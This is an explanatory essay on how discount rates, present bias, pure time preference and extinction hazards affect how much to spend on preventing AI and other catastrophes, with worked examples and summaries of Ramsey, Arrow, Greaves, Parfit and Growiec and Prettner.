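# Discounting future risks in allocating AI safety resources

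## What does a discount rate do to a future AI risk?

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. Governments do it when they compare the price of a railway today with the journeys it will shorten in thirty years, and companies do it when they decide whether an investment will be profitable. Discounting matters for AI safety because most safety work uses resources now to avert harm later. Those resources are money, research staff, computing power and sometimes time lost to a delayed product. The amount worth committing depends partly on how much weight the later harm gets today, and decision-makers don't all give it the same weight.

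In an invented example, a programme of safety research costs $50 million today and would lower the chance of an AI disaster by one in ten thousand. The disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, so the programme prevents $100 million of damage on average. A philanthropic funder, a government ministry and an AI company must each decide whether to pay for it. All three believe these figures and count all the damage, whoever would suffer it (a generous assumption about the company, and perhaps about the ministry). They differ only in their yearly discount rates, which are 1.5% for the funder, 3% for the ministry and 20% for the company.

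To compare $50 million now with $100 million later, each works out the present value (PV) of the later sum:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

Here B is the expected benefit minus any costs in the same year, t is the number of years until it arrives, and r is the discount rate. Freeman and Groom (2026) use the formula in this form in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the UK Treasury commissioned. The fraction 1/(1 + r)^t is the discount factor, the weight today of one unit at the later date. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes it as the most that society should give up today to gain one unit at that date. At 3%, each year of waiting divides the weight by 1.03. After five years the factor is 0.86, so the ministry values the $100 million at $86 million.

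If the disaster would come in five years, the funder values the programme's benefit at $93 million, the ministry at $86 million and the company at $40 million, so the funder and the ministry pay and the company refuses. If it would come in thirty years, the three figures fall to $64 million, $41 million and about $420,000, and only the funder still pays. At a hundred years, even the funder's figure is only $23 million and nobody pays, although none of the three has changed its beliefs about the danger.

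These sums are all in constant prices. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), part of the British government's manual for judging public projects, tells analysts to remove inflation from the figures before discounting them and warns against adding it to the discount rate.

### Four reasons for discounting

A discount rate of 3% can be based on pure time preference, rising incomes, the chance that the benefit never arrives, or the return that the money could earn elsewhere. It helps to consider these reasons separately because some apply to an AI disaster much better than others.

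Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. Suppose that curing a headache this year and curing one in 2056 would bring the same relief, with the same certainty, to people equally well off. Anyone who still prefers the earlier cure has a pure time preference. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving underlies most modern discounting, called the practice "ethically indefensible" (quoted in Beard and Kaczmarek, *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*). Philosophers and economists still disagree about it.

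Rising incomes are a reason to discount future benefits, even for someone who cares equally about present and future people. An extra $100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so if people in thirty years are richer than people today, it will do less good then than now. This argument applies to goods and assumes growth. A disaster that left people poorer would reverse it, since help is worth most to people who have lost a great deal. Freeman and Groom accept this reasoning for what they call social insurance, meaning public projects that pay off mainly when society is in severe trouble. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks, for which they recommend half the rate they propose for ordinary projects. They do not discuss AI, but work that averts an AI disaster seems to fit the description.

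A future benefit may also never arrive. A dam built to save lives in 2080 saves none if an earthquake destroys it in 2050, or if nobody lives in the valley by then. Economists express this risk as a hazard rate, the chance per year that such an event happens if it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate reduces expected benefits almost exactly as a discount rate does. At 0.1% a year, the rate the economist Nicholas Stern assumed for human extinction in his 2006 review of climate change, a benefit a century away keeps about 90% of its weight, compared with 37% at 1% a year. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that the discount rate must include extinction risk, whereas people can hedge against their own deaths, wholly or partly, by having children.

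Beard and Kaczmarek point out that only background risk belongs in the discount rate, meaning risk that the choice at hand does not affect. If an AI safety programme lowers the chance of extinction, that reduction is its benefit. An analyst who includes that risk in the discount rate, and doesn't adjust the rate for the programme, treats as fixed what the programme would change. A method for checking today's AI models may also be useless on the models of 2035, which makes spending on it less attractive. Freeman and Groom would include this possibility in the estimate of benefits, where others can see and dispute it, rather than in the discount rate.

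The last reason for discounting is the return the money could earn elsewhere. At 5% a year, $100 becomes about $128 in five years. A safety project that costs $100 and brings $120 of benefit in five years therefore does worse than an investment at 5% whose proceeds go to the same people. For a company, the relevant return is its cost of capital, the yearly return its investors require. This argument holds only if the proceeds can later buy something as good as what the project would have provided, and they would be of little use in year five if the disaster came in year four.

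Pure time preference, income growth and the hazard rate add together. The return on capital is not part of that sum because it is used for a different comparison. According to Greaves, a project is better than spending the money on consumption today if its return exceeds a rate based on people's welfare, but it is the best investment available only if no other investment returns more. If the welfare-based rate is 3%, other investments earn 6%, and a project earns 4%, the project is better than consuming the money but worse than investing it elsewhere. The two rates would be equal if society were already saving the right amount.

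### The Ramsey rule

Ramsey wanted to know how much of its income a society should save. Beard and Kaczmarek explain his reasoning through two mistaken people. The first does not care when he enjoys his wealth, now or later. Since savings grow, he always does better by waiting another year, so he lives in poverty while his fortune grows. The second cares only about today, so he spends everything, borrows more and also ends up poor. The best course lies between the two and depends on how fast an extra unit of consumption loses its value as people grow richer.

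The rule that carries Ramsey's name (the formula itself does not appear in his paper) makes this exact. Society gives up k units of consumption today in order to have one more unit at time t. Write u′(c) for the extra welfare that one more unit brings to someone who already consumes c. Today's loss is k × u′(c₀), and the later gain is u′(cₜ). If pure time preference shrinks the weight of later welfare at a rate δ, the exchange breaks even when

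k × u′(c₀) = e^(−δt) × u′(cₜ)

Consumption grows at a rate g in the meantime. The number η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value: when consumption rises by 1%, u′ falls by η%. So u′ falls by ηg each year, and u′(cₜ) equals e^(−ηgt) × u′(c₀). Put that into the equation, cancel u′(c₀) from both sides, and

k = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

But k, the most that it is worth giving up today for one unit at time t, is the discount factor. The discount rate that goes with it is

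r = δ + ηg

The exponential form, e^(−rt), is the continuous-time version of 1/(1 + r)^t, and at low rates the two give nearly the same answer.

HM Treasury's guidance of February 2026, for example, sets δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%. An η of 1 means that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The rule gives 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 2.5%. The Treasury adds 1 percentage point for catastrophic and systemic risks, which brings the rate to 3.5%. The government has since lowered its headline rate to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported in November.

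Greaves describes the best-known disagreement over which numbers to use in this rule, which concerns climate change. Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an economist who built one of the standard climate models, used a δ of 1%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which gives 5%. They reached very different conclusions about how much to spend on cutting emissions, and Greaves attributes almost all of the difference to their discount rates. Authors do not always mean the same thing by δ. Stern's 0.1%, for example, is an allowance for extinction and includes no impatience.

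The Ramsey rule's authority is less clear than its algebra suggests. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje asked more than 200 experts for a long-term discount rate and, separately, for its component parts. Only a minority gave answers that fit together as the rule requires. In their study for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom say that the rule is not an accounting identity, and they check its result against bond yields, a survey and foreign practice. The rule is best read as a way to lay out the reasons for a rate, so that people who disagree can find the term they disagree about.

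### Harm in five years and harm in a century

The table gives the weight today of one unit of harm at three dates and four rates.

| Discount rate | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 3% | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 7% | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.004 | about zero |

Raising the annual discount rate from 1.5% to 3% lowers the weight given to a harm five years away by about 7%, but it cuts the weight of a harm a century away to less than a quarter of what it was. Raising the rate from 1.5% to 7% reduces the five-year weight by less than a quarter and the hundred-year weight almost 200-fold. The effect grows with time because discounting compounds, so a small difference in the yearly rate applies again for every year of waiting.

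In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, the experts' median rate was 2%, and over 90% of them found a rate somewhere between 1% and 3% acceptable, a narrower range than the table covers. At 1%, a harm five years away counts for 0.95 as much as the same harm today, and at 3% it counts for 0.86, a difference of about a tenth. For a harm a century away, the weights are 0.37 and 0.05, a sevenfold difference. So even people who broadly agree about discounting, and would give nearly the same weight to a risk five years away, can disagree a great deal about a risk a century away.

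Which column matters for AI depends on when the disaster would happen. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, discusses catastrophic risks over the next decade. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), another economic model of AI risk, uses a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, harm ten years away has a weight of 0.74, a modest reduction compared with the uncertainty about the risk itself. In the invented case above, the programme's benefit would rise tenfold if it lowered the chance of disaster by one in a thousand instead of one in ten thousand. Switching from the company's 20% rate to the funder's 1.5%, with the disaster five years away, multiplies the benefit by only 2.3. Disagreements about near-term AI risk are therefore more likely to come from different estimates of the danger than from different discount rates, unless one side uses a rate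 of around 20%.

The one large exception is a disaster whose harm continues long after the event. If a disaster in five years killed everyone, or left people permanently worse off, there would be losses in every later year, each with its own discount factor. Suppose the disaster causes a loss of one unit a year from year five onward, without end. The present value of the whole loss is about 63 units at a discount rate of 1.5%, 30 at 3%, 11 at 7% and 2.4 at 20%. The rate matters a good deal here, even though the disaster is only five years away, because each loss is discounted according to when it occurs. For extinction, much of the harm occurs long after the event if one counts the people who would have lived later.

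### Putting a money value on a life

Much of the harm that people fear from AI is death, which must be expressed in money to be used in the formula. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation defines it as what people would pay for safety improvements that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, and each would pay $142 to eliminate it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department now publishes that figure for 2025 in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Jones uses $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States.

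The $14.2 million figure describes how people trade small risks against money, not a price anyone has put on an identified person's life. It applies less well as the risk grows, because an average doesn't make anyone able to pay $14.2 million to escape certain death.

At a 3% discount rate, preventing a death thirty years from now is worth $14.2 million × 0.41, or about $5.9 million today. This seems to count a person who dies in thirty years as less than half of a person who dies now, and critics have objected strongly. Viscusi (2007), in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, quotes two of them, Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who observed that at 5% a billion deaths in 500 years are less serious than one death today. Their arithmetic is right, since at 5% one death today outweighs some 39 billion deaths 500 years from now.

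But the $5.9 million is the amount of money someone would need to invest today at 3% to have $14.2 million in thirty years, enough to pay for the same reduction in risk then. Someone can accept this and still believe that the two deaths are equally bad.

The calculation also leaves out growth in the value of a statistical life, which rises because people pay more for safety as they grow richer. The US Department of Transportation's figure was $9.1 million in 2012 and has since risen with prices and real incomes. An analyst who discounts future lives has to increase their money value first. HM Treasury's guidance of February 2026 reaches much the same result by discounting effects on health and life at 1.5%, compared with 3.5% for other effects. The lower rate omits the term for rising incomes, because an extra year of life does not bring less welfare when the person living it is richer. Freeman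 and Groom would instead convert health into money in each year and discount it at the same rate as everything else. They note that the answer barely changes if the money value of health rises by 2% a year. For example, over thirty years, $14.2 million growing at 2% a year becomes $25.7 million, which has a present value of $9.2 million at 3.5%. Discounting a constant $14.2 million at 1.5% gives $9.1 million.

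That 1.5% consists of 1% for catastrophe and systemic risk and 0.5% for pure time preference. Only the 0.5% treats a later life as worth less because it is later, and over thirty years it reduces the value by about 14%. The $5.9 million figure seemed to undervalue future people mostly because the calculation held the value of their lives constant while everything else grew. Letting that value grow also weakens the objection about the billion deaths, but does not fully answer it. If the value of a life rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 5%, a billion deaths in 500 years weigh about as much as 500 deaths today. That conclusion is still startling, and defending it requires an argument for the remaining 3%.

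### Present bias

Everything so far assumes that a funder or company sticks to its chosen discount rate, but people often do not. Present bias, the extra weight people give to the immediate present on top of any steady discounting, makes them put off what they had planned to do.

Suppose an AI company is considering a round of safety testing that costs 10 units of effort and yields 15 units of benefit a year later. The managers give full weight to whatever is happening now and a weight of 0.6 to everything that is not, whether it is one year away or two. To keep the sums simple, they do no other discounting. When they plan the testing a year ahead, both its cost and its benefit lie in the future:

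0.6 × (15 − 10) = +3

The testing looks worthwhile and they put it in next year's plan. A year passes and the work is due to start. Its cost is now immediate, while its benefit is still a year off:

0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1

The managers cancel the testing, even though they have learned nothing new about it, its cost has not risen, and its benefit has not shrunk. Economists call such a reversal time inconsistency. It can happen repeatedly. After cancelling this year's round, the managers find that next year's is worth +3 and schedule it, fully intending to run it.

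Steady discounting does not produce this, however steep it is. A company that discounts at 20% a year values the 15 units at 12.5 when the testing is due, and gains 2.5 by going ahead. A year earlier, that gain is worth about 2.1, so the company plans the testing and then carries it out. At 60% a year, the testing is a loss from either date, so the company never plans it.

A change of mind over time does not always lead to a broken plan. Greaves describes a man called Ben who cuts the weight of future pleasure by 60% for each day of delay but counts past and present pleasure in full. On Monday he can choose between one doughnut on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. Tuesday's doughnut is worth 0.40 to him and Wednesday's pair 0.32, so he chooses Tuesday's. On Tuesday he still prefers that choice. On Wednesday he counts both days in full and wishes he had waited. Ben foresees this regret, but he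 never reverses a decision. The managers do reverse theirs, so commitment is valuable to them. If they know their own habits, they have reason to bind themselves while the testing still looks worth +3, for example with a contract or a public promise that would be damaging to break.

Present bias also makes it hard to infer an organisation's discount rate from its actions. Giving up 10 units for 15 a year later is worthwhile only at a steady annual discount rate below 50%. An outsider would therefore infer a rate below 50% from the managers' plan alone, but a rate above 50% from the cancellation alone.

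## Should harm to people count for less because it comes later?

Pure time preference is the only reason for discounting that depends on the date alone. At a rate of 1% a year, a year of good life a century from now counts 37% as much as one today, even if both are certain and the two people are equally well off. Philosophers and economists have argued for more than a century about whether this is acceptable.

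### The case for a zero rate

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, attributed pure time preference to "the weakness of the imagination" and left it out of his main calculation. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian philosopher, had already argued, in a passage reproduced on the website Quotewise, that the date at which someone lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. His one qualification was that people are less sure how their actions will affect posterity.

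Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, puts "argument" in quotation marks when she describes this reasoning, with some justification, since the claim that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs just restates the zero rate. But she also sets out two arguments with more substance.

The first comes from the economist Tyler Cowen and rests on the Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah would have 80 units of welfare if she lived in this century and 90 if she lived in the next, and everyone else would fare the same either way. By the Pareto principle, the later life is the better outcome. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, 90 units a century away count for only 33, so a planner using that rate would choose the earlier life, which is worse for Sarah and no better for anyone else.

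The second argument is about the past. If a 1% annual rate applies to both past and future, a death in 1926 was 2.7 times as bad as the same death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people's judgements change as time passes even though they have learned nothing, as Ben's did with his doughnuts.

In 1984, and again with Cowen in their 1992 essay "Against the Social Discount Rate", the philosopher Derek Parfit examined the reasons given for discounting welfare one by one and argued that none of them justifies counting it for less just because it comes later.

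One reason given for discounting later benefits is that they are uncertain. Parfit answered that the probability should go into the estimate of the benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek, who defend a positive rate, concede that when the risk is extinction, the disagreement is at one level only about terminology. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends positive rates against Parfit as a discount for probability. But a rate defended this way is a hazard rate, which Sidgwick could have accepted.

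Another argument for discounting is that future people will be richer. Parfit replied that some of them won't be, and that it is wrong to discount a poor person's welfare in 2100 because other people alive then are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek, however, find it unfair to ask even today's billionaires to relieve future poverty when many people alive then may be far better able to afford it. This is a reasonable point about who should pay, but it doesn't make poverty in 2100 any less bad. It also doesn't apply to harm that only people alive beforehand can prevent, such as a disaster in 2040 that the rich of 2100 cannot pay to stop.

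### How much saving would a zero rate require?

The most influential objection to a zero discount rate is that it would ruin the present generation. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) took this objection from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who himself preferred on ethical grounds to treat generations alike.

In a hypothetical world that never ends, every generation consumes the same perishable income, and only the first has a chance to invest. For each unit it gives up, people receive an extra 0.01 units in every later year, forever. Without time preference, the first generation's loss is finite and the later gains, however small, add up to infinity, so it ought to give up more no matter how much it has already given up. At a pure time preference rate of 1%, the endless gains are worth 1 unit, which only matches the first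 unit given up, and the case for sacrifice disappears.

One of Greaves's replies is that humanity will not last for ever, so it seems perverse to base ethics for the actual world on paradoxes of infinity. She thinks the most powerful practical reply may be the economist Partha Dasgupta's, that any positive discount rate removes the infinity, even one far too small to affect any decision.

But even a tiny discount rate can require an enormous sacrifice. At 0.001% a year, the stream in Koopmans's example is worth 1,000 units for each unit given up. If η, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, is 1.5, the first generation would have to live on about a hundredth of its income. Arrow therefore relied on a second version of the argument, which doesn't involve infinity. He held that very high sacrifices are unacceptable too, and that a zero rate requires them even in an ordinary economy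 where every generation can invest.

Under Ramsey's rule for saving, the amount saved multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption should equal the gap between current welfare and the highest attainable welfare, which he called Bliss. He applied it to a family with £500 a year. If they spend £200, their welfare is 3 on a scale where Bliss is 8, and spending one more pound would add about 1/60. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, since 300 × 1/60 = 5, which is the gap between 3 and 8. He admitted that this much saving was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest".

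Arrow's version replaces the invented scale with a standard utility function, u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), with η above 1. Its values are negative and rise towards zero, so Bliss is zero. If s is the amount saved, the rule becomes

s × c^(−η) = c^(1−η)/(η − 1)

which gives s = c/(η − 1). Income is s + c, so the share of income saved is 1/η. Arrow took η to be 1.5 at most, which means saving at least two-thirds of income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that pure time preference has to be positive, tentatively about 1%.

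Arrow's proposed pure rate of 1% does little to reduce the saving required. If capital earns a constant return α, the Ramsey rule implies that consumption should grow at (α − δ)/η a year. Keeping capital growing at the same pace requires saving a share (1 − δ/α)/η of income. With a 5% return and η at 1.5, raising the pure rate δ from zero to 1% lowers the saving share only from 67% to 53%. Reducing the share to 25% would require a pure rate of about 3.1%.

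Other economists in Greaves's survey keep δ at zero and change the rest of the model. Setting η to 3, so that extra consumption loses its value faster, lowers the share to a third. Technical progress lowers it further, because people grow richer without anyone saving for it. Raising η also lowers the weight of benefits to future people who are richer than people today, but it raises the weight of benefits to those who are poorer. A higher δ lowers both weights.

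Cowen and Parfit replied differently, arguing that people can value later welfare as much as present welfare without being obliged to maximise the total. A woman can believe that a stranger's child matters as much as her own and still not be obliged to split her income equally between them. On this view, Arrow's figures limit what the present generation owes without reducing the value of later lives. Arrow came close to agreeing when he ended his lecture by saying that people need not comply fully with impersonal moral obligations.

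### Favouring people who are close

If parents may favour their children over strangers, perhaps a generation may favour itself and its immediate successors. Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers may agree so widely on a zero rate because they have neglected reasons like this, which depend on who is acting and how they are related to those affected. Similarly, Beard and Kaczmarek think it absurd to say that present welfare is better than future welfare, but not to say that people have special duties to those around them and that these duties weaken with time.

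This is the best argument for a positive rate, since it explains how someone could accept everything Sidgwick said and still discount. Its weakness is that it doesn't produce a constant annual rate. Arrow proposed that each generation gives full weight to its own welfare and the same lower weight to the welfare of every later generation. A death in 200 years would then count as much as a death in 100 years, whereas at a steady 1% a year it would count for little more than a third as much. He cited a survey in which people valued benefits in 100 years and in 200 years almost equally.

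Mogensen's own proposal, which he calls discounting for kinship, gives the next generation more weight because its members are the present generation's children. The weight declines gradually for later generations, who are more and more distantly related. But he acknowledges, in a passage that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, that the weight ultimately depends on distance in the family tree, not distance in time.

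Arrow addressed the missing rate by treating saving as a game between generations, building on work by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak. No generation controls what the next one does with its inheritance, so each must choose how much to save based on what it expects its successors to do. Arrow observed that the outcome looks much as if every generation had applied some constant discount rate. That may well describe how generations behave, but it is a poor guide to how they should behave. Each generation in the model would like all its successors to count equally, and the constant rate emerges only because no generation can bind the next.

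According to Mogensen, Parfit also objected that special relations give no reason to discount grave harms. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education even when they would do more good for a stranger, but he may not poison the stranger's well to pay for it. If the objection holds, the present generation may keep much of its wealth, but it may not discount deaths that it causes in 2150. The objection seems weaker for harms that the present generation fails to prevent but did not cause.

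### Should governments follow their citizens?

People discount their own futures, and some economists think a democratic government should therefore do the same. In the dispute over climate change, William Nordhaus accused Nicholas Stern's review of adopting the "lofty vantage point of the world social planner", and Martin Weitzman accused Stern of paternalism. The economist Stephen Marglin had stated as a principle in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Arthur Pigou had held the opposite view a generation earlier, that government is a trustee for the unborn as well as for living citizens.

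Greaves collects the replies to Marglin's side. In the first, Cowen and Parfit, among others, argue that evidence of people discounting their own later welfare has no bearing on how a government should treat other people. A man who spends his pension at fifty bears the loss himself at seventy, but a government that discounts the welfare of people born in 2090 imposes the loss on people who had no vote. Cowen and Parfit also thought that the appeal to democracy misunderstands the purpose of a report such as Stern's, which is to contribute to public debate. Voters who dislike its ethics can reject it.

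The first reply seems decisive for harm to future generations. It is much weaker for harm ten years away, because most of the victims would be today's citizens, whose preferences a government would normally respect. The remaining reply in that case is that impatience is irrational, and that even a government concerned only with its own citizens need not act on their mistaken preferences.

### What experts recommend

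Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed 627 experts who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked what pure and overall discount rates an international organisation should use for public projects with effects more than a century ahead. About 30% answered with numbers.

| | Pure time preference | Social discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 180 | 181 |
| Median | 0.5% | 2% |
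| Mean | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Most common answer | 0% | 2% |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Range | 0% to 8% | 0% to 10% |

About 38% of the answers on pure time preference were between 0% and 0.1%, so Ramsey's view has more support than any other single position. A minority chose much higher rates, which raises the mean to twice the median. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the broad consensus for a rate at or near zero that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported.

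The consensus may exist in philosophy, where Mogensen finds broad agreement on a pure rate of zero, but this sample consists of people who publish in economics journals. Agreement on the ethics would not have settled the overall rate either. Respondents whose pure rate was one percentage point higher recommended a social discount rate only 0.34 points higher on average. Most thought the social discount rate should reflect both market returns and justice between generations, though the median respondent gave justice 70% of the weight.

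### Comparisons that hold at any rate

Some choices don't depend on whether, or how much, we discount future harm. If two harms fall on the same date, discounting reduces the weight of both by the same proportion, so a hundred deaths in 2090 are worse than fifty deaths in 2090 at any discount rate.

It is also possible to rank some programmes whose benefits arrive at different dates. Keep a running total of the welfare each one produces. If one programme's total is ahead or level at every date, that programme is at least as good at every rate from zero upwards. Write d for its lead over the other programme at each date (negative when it does worse), S for the running total of those leads, and w for the weight on welfare at that date. Rearranging the weighted sum gives

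Σ wₜ dₜ = Σ (wₜ − wₜ₊₁) Sₜ

where the weight after the last date is zero. The weights never rise with time, so no bracket is negative. If no S is negative either, the total cannot be. The result doesn't even need a constant rate, so it covers Arrow's generation that counts itself fully and all its successors at one half.

Three hypothetical health programmes cost the same and prevent the following numbers of deaths. The lives saved are equally long and equally good.

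| Programme | In 5 years | In 30 years | In 100 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 40 | 130 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 45 | 130 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 60 | 140 |

A's running total is 60, then 90, then 130. B's is 50, then 85, then 130, so A is never behind. The two are equal at a zero rate and A is better at any positive rate, so Ramsey and Arrow could both choose A without agreeing on the rate. C trails A for most of the century but ends ten lives ahead, so the choice between A and C depends on the rate. They break even at about 0.6% a year. An adviser who used the survey's median pure rate, 0.5%, would choose C, and one who used the mean, 1.1%, would choose A.

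The test can rank ways of spending a budget, but it can't determine whether to have one. Spending that takes something from people today and helps others later makes the running total negative at first, and whether the later gains make up for it depends on the discount rate.

### Future generations and people now alive

Suppose a disaster ten years from now would kill everyone. Without it, one of the victims, a woman, would have lived another forty years, and humanity would have continued indefinitely with today's population and level of welfare. The table shows both losses, discounted for pure time preference only. One column is in years of the woman's life, and the other is in years of all humanity's welfare.

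| Pure time preference | The woman's 40 years | Humanity's whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | no limit |
| 0.1% | 39 | 990 |
| 0.5% | 34 | 190 |
| 1.1% | 29 | 81 |

Raising the discount rate from 0.1% to 1.1% cuts the woman's loss by about a quarter and divides humanity's by twelve. At a zero rate, humanity's loss is infinite unless something else would have ended the species, which is one reason the background chance of extinction matters so much. A government that counted only people now alive would value their lives nearly the same at Ramsey's rate or Arrow's, since even at Arrow's 1% the woman's 40 years count as 30. If it also counts the people who would have lived later, the choice between 0.1% and 1.1% matters as much as a twelvefold change in the probability of the disaster.

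## Does the chance of extinction weaken the case for preventing it?

Without pure time preference, the value of humanity's future depends on how long humanity is likely to last. Suppose that extinction has a constant hazard rate M and that every year in which people exist brings the same welfare, u. People are alive this year, the chance that they are alive next year is 1 − M, and the chance that they are alive in t years is (1 − M)^t. Multiplying each year's welfare by the chance of reaching it gives the expected value of the future:

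V = u + (1 − M)u + (1 − M)²u + …

Everything after the first term is (1 − M) times the whole sum, so V = u + (1 − M)V, and therefore

V = u/M

If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the expected value of the future is 100 years of welfare at today's level, or 1,000 years if the risk is 0.1%. A planner who faced no risk, but gave welfare 1% less weight for each year of delay, would also value the future at 100 years. That planner would make the same investments as one who faced the 1% risk, although they would disagree about ethics. The planner who faced the risk would think later people matter just as much but may never exist.

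That is a good reason to spend less on a sea wall that nobody will need until 2100, but it is much less obviously a reason to spend less on preventing extinction.

### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner argue that the chance of extinction weakens the case for preventing it. Their model separates the extinction hazard M from individual mortality m, the chance that a person dies in a given year while humanity survives. Both are constant, so an eighty-year-old is no more likely to die in a given year than a twenty-year-old, an assumption economists call "perpetual youth". The model leaves out every other reason for discounting.

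A selfish person gives next year's welfare a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), where M is the risk of extinction and m is his risk of dying from other causes. The two risks count in the same way because dying alone and dying with everyone else are equally bad for someone who cares only about himself. The head of a dynasty, who cares about descendants as much as about himself, also counts births, so the weight becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. When births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and the weight is 1 − M. For a social planner who adds up everyone's welfare, the weight approaches 1 − M in the long run.

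Having children offsets individual mortality, because the children can enjoy what their parents saved, but it does not offset extinction, which kills the children too. Growiec and Prettner also consider the interests of a "selfish gene", for which children are only a partial hedge because each inherits about half of a parent's genes.

Suppose m is 1%, the population is stable, and people raise their estimate of M from 0.1% to 1%. The value of the selfish person's future falls from 91 years of welfare to 50, and the value of the dynasty's falls from 1,000 to 100. So the people who care most about their descendants have the most reason to become less patient. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent extinction, and that less prevention then increases the danger further. They offer this as one reason humanity spends so little on preventing climate disasters,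 pandemics and AI catastrophes.

Growiec and Prettner's argument is hard to reconcile with present neglect. In their model, people's impatience depends on their beliefs about the hazard, and they observe that governments behave as if the hazard were close to zero. People who don't believe in a hazard won't become impatient because of it. The argument works better as a prediction of what would happen if governments started to believe the warnings, and even then the effect might be small. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments in which people discount at about 33% a year on average, and macroeconomic models that use about 5%. Adding 0.9 percentage points of hazard lowers the value of a permanent benefit by about 15% at a 5% discount rate, but by less than 3% at a 33% rate.

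They also allow an exception for interventions that people believe would lower the hazard, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities or some kinds of safety research. People could approve such an intervention and reduce their estimate of the danger at the same time. This is a very large exception, because lowering the hazard is the whole purpose of work to prevent extinction. But it doesn't remove the paradox completely, because the same reduction in risk can be worth less in a more dangerous world even when everybody trusts the project.

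### How long the danger lasts

Take a programme that cuts this year's extinction hazard by 0.1 percentage points and has no effect in later years. One time in a thousand, it saves everything that would have followed. If the hazard is constant, its value is therefore

0.001 × u/M

The table gives this value, in years of humanity's welfare, for two constant hazards and for one that falls after ten years. Each case is shown first without pure time preference and then with the 1% a year that Arrow suggested.

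| Extinction hazard | No pure time preference | Pure time preference of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year for ever | 0.1 years | 0.05 years |
| 0.1% a year for ever | 1 year | 0.09 years |
| 1% a year for ten years, then 0.01% | about 9 years | 0.09 years |

The paradox arises from comparing the two constant hazards, because the programme is worth ten times less where the danger is ten times greater. But if a 1% hazard lasts only ten years, the programme is worth about ninety times more than if the hazard lasts for ever, although the danger this year is the same. This is because someone who survives this year has a 91% chance of surviving the other nine dangerous years, and the period after that is worth about 10,000 years of welfare. The paradox therefore depends on the danger lasting. A single constant discount rate can't represent a temporary danger, which is why the philosopher Toby Ord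 suggests discounting for catastrophe at a rate that varies over time, as *The discount rate is not zero* recounts.

With a pure time preference of 1%, the ninetyfold gap shrinks to less than twofold, because welfare thousands of years away hardly counts. So the duration of the danger matters most to people who reject pure time preference. It matters little to anyone who counts only people now alive, since someone with forty years left can expect to live about 33 of them under a permanent 1% hazard and 39 under a permanent 0.1% hazard. Pure time preference also matters little on that view.

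The comparison also assumes that the same money cuts the hazard by the same number of percentage points in both cases. Where the hazard is 0.1%, a cut of 0.1 points means eliminating all risk of extinction for a year, which no real programme could do. Suppose instead that the money halves this year's hazard. Without pure time preference, that is worth half a year of welfare whether the hazard is 1% or 0.1%. With a 1% pure rate, it is worth 0.25 years when the hazard is 1% and 0.05 years when it is 0.1%, so the incentive is five times as strong at the higher hazard. Permanently lowering the hazard to 0.01% would also be worth more in the more dangerous world, even without time preference. It would be worth 9,900 years of welfare starting from 1% and 9,000 starting from 0.1%.

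### Will the danger pass?

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) uses the same arithmetic to argue against the view that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. Existential risk includes extinction and any equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, though his models treat all of it as extinction. He builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski that counts in centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, in line with some well-known estimates, the expected value of the future, allowing for this century's risk, is only four centuries of welfare. At 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases.

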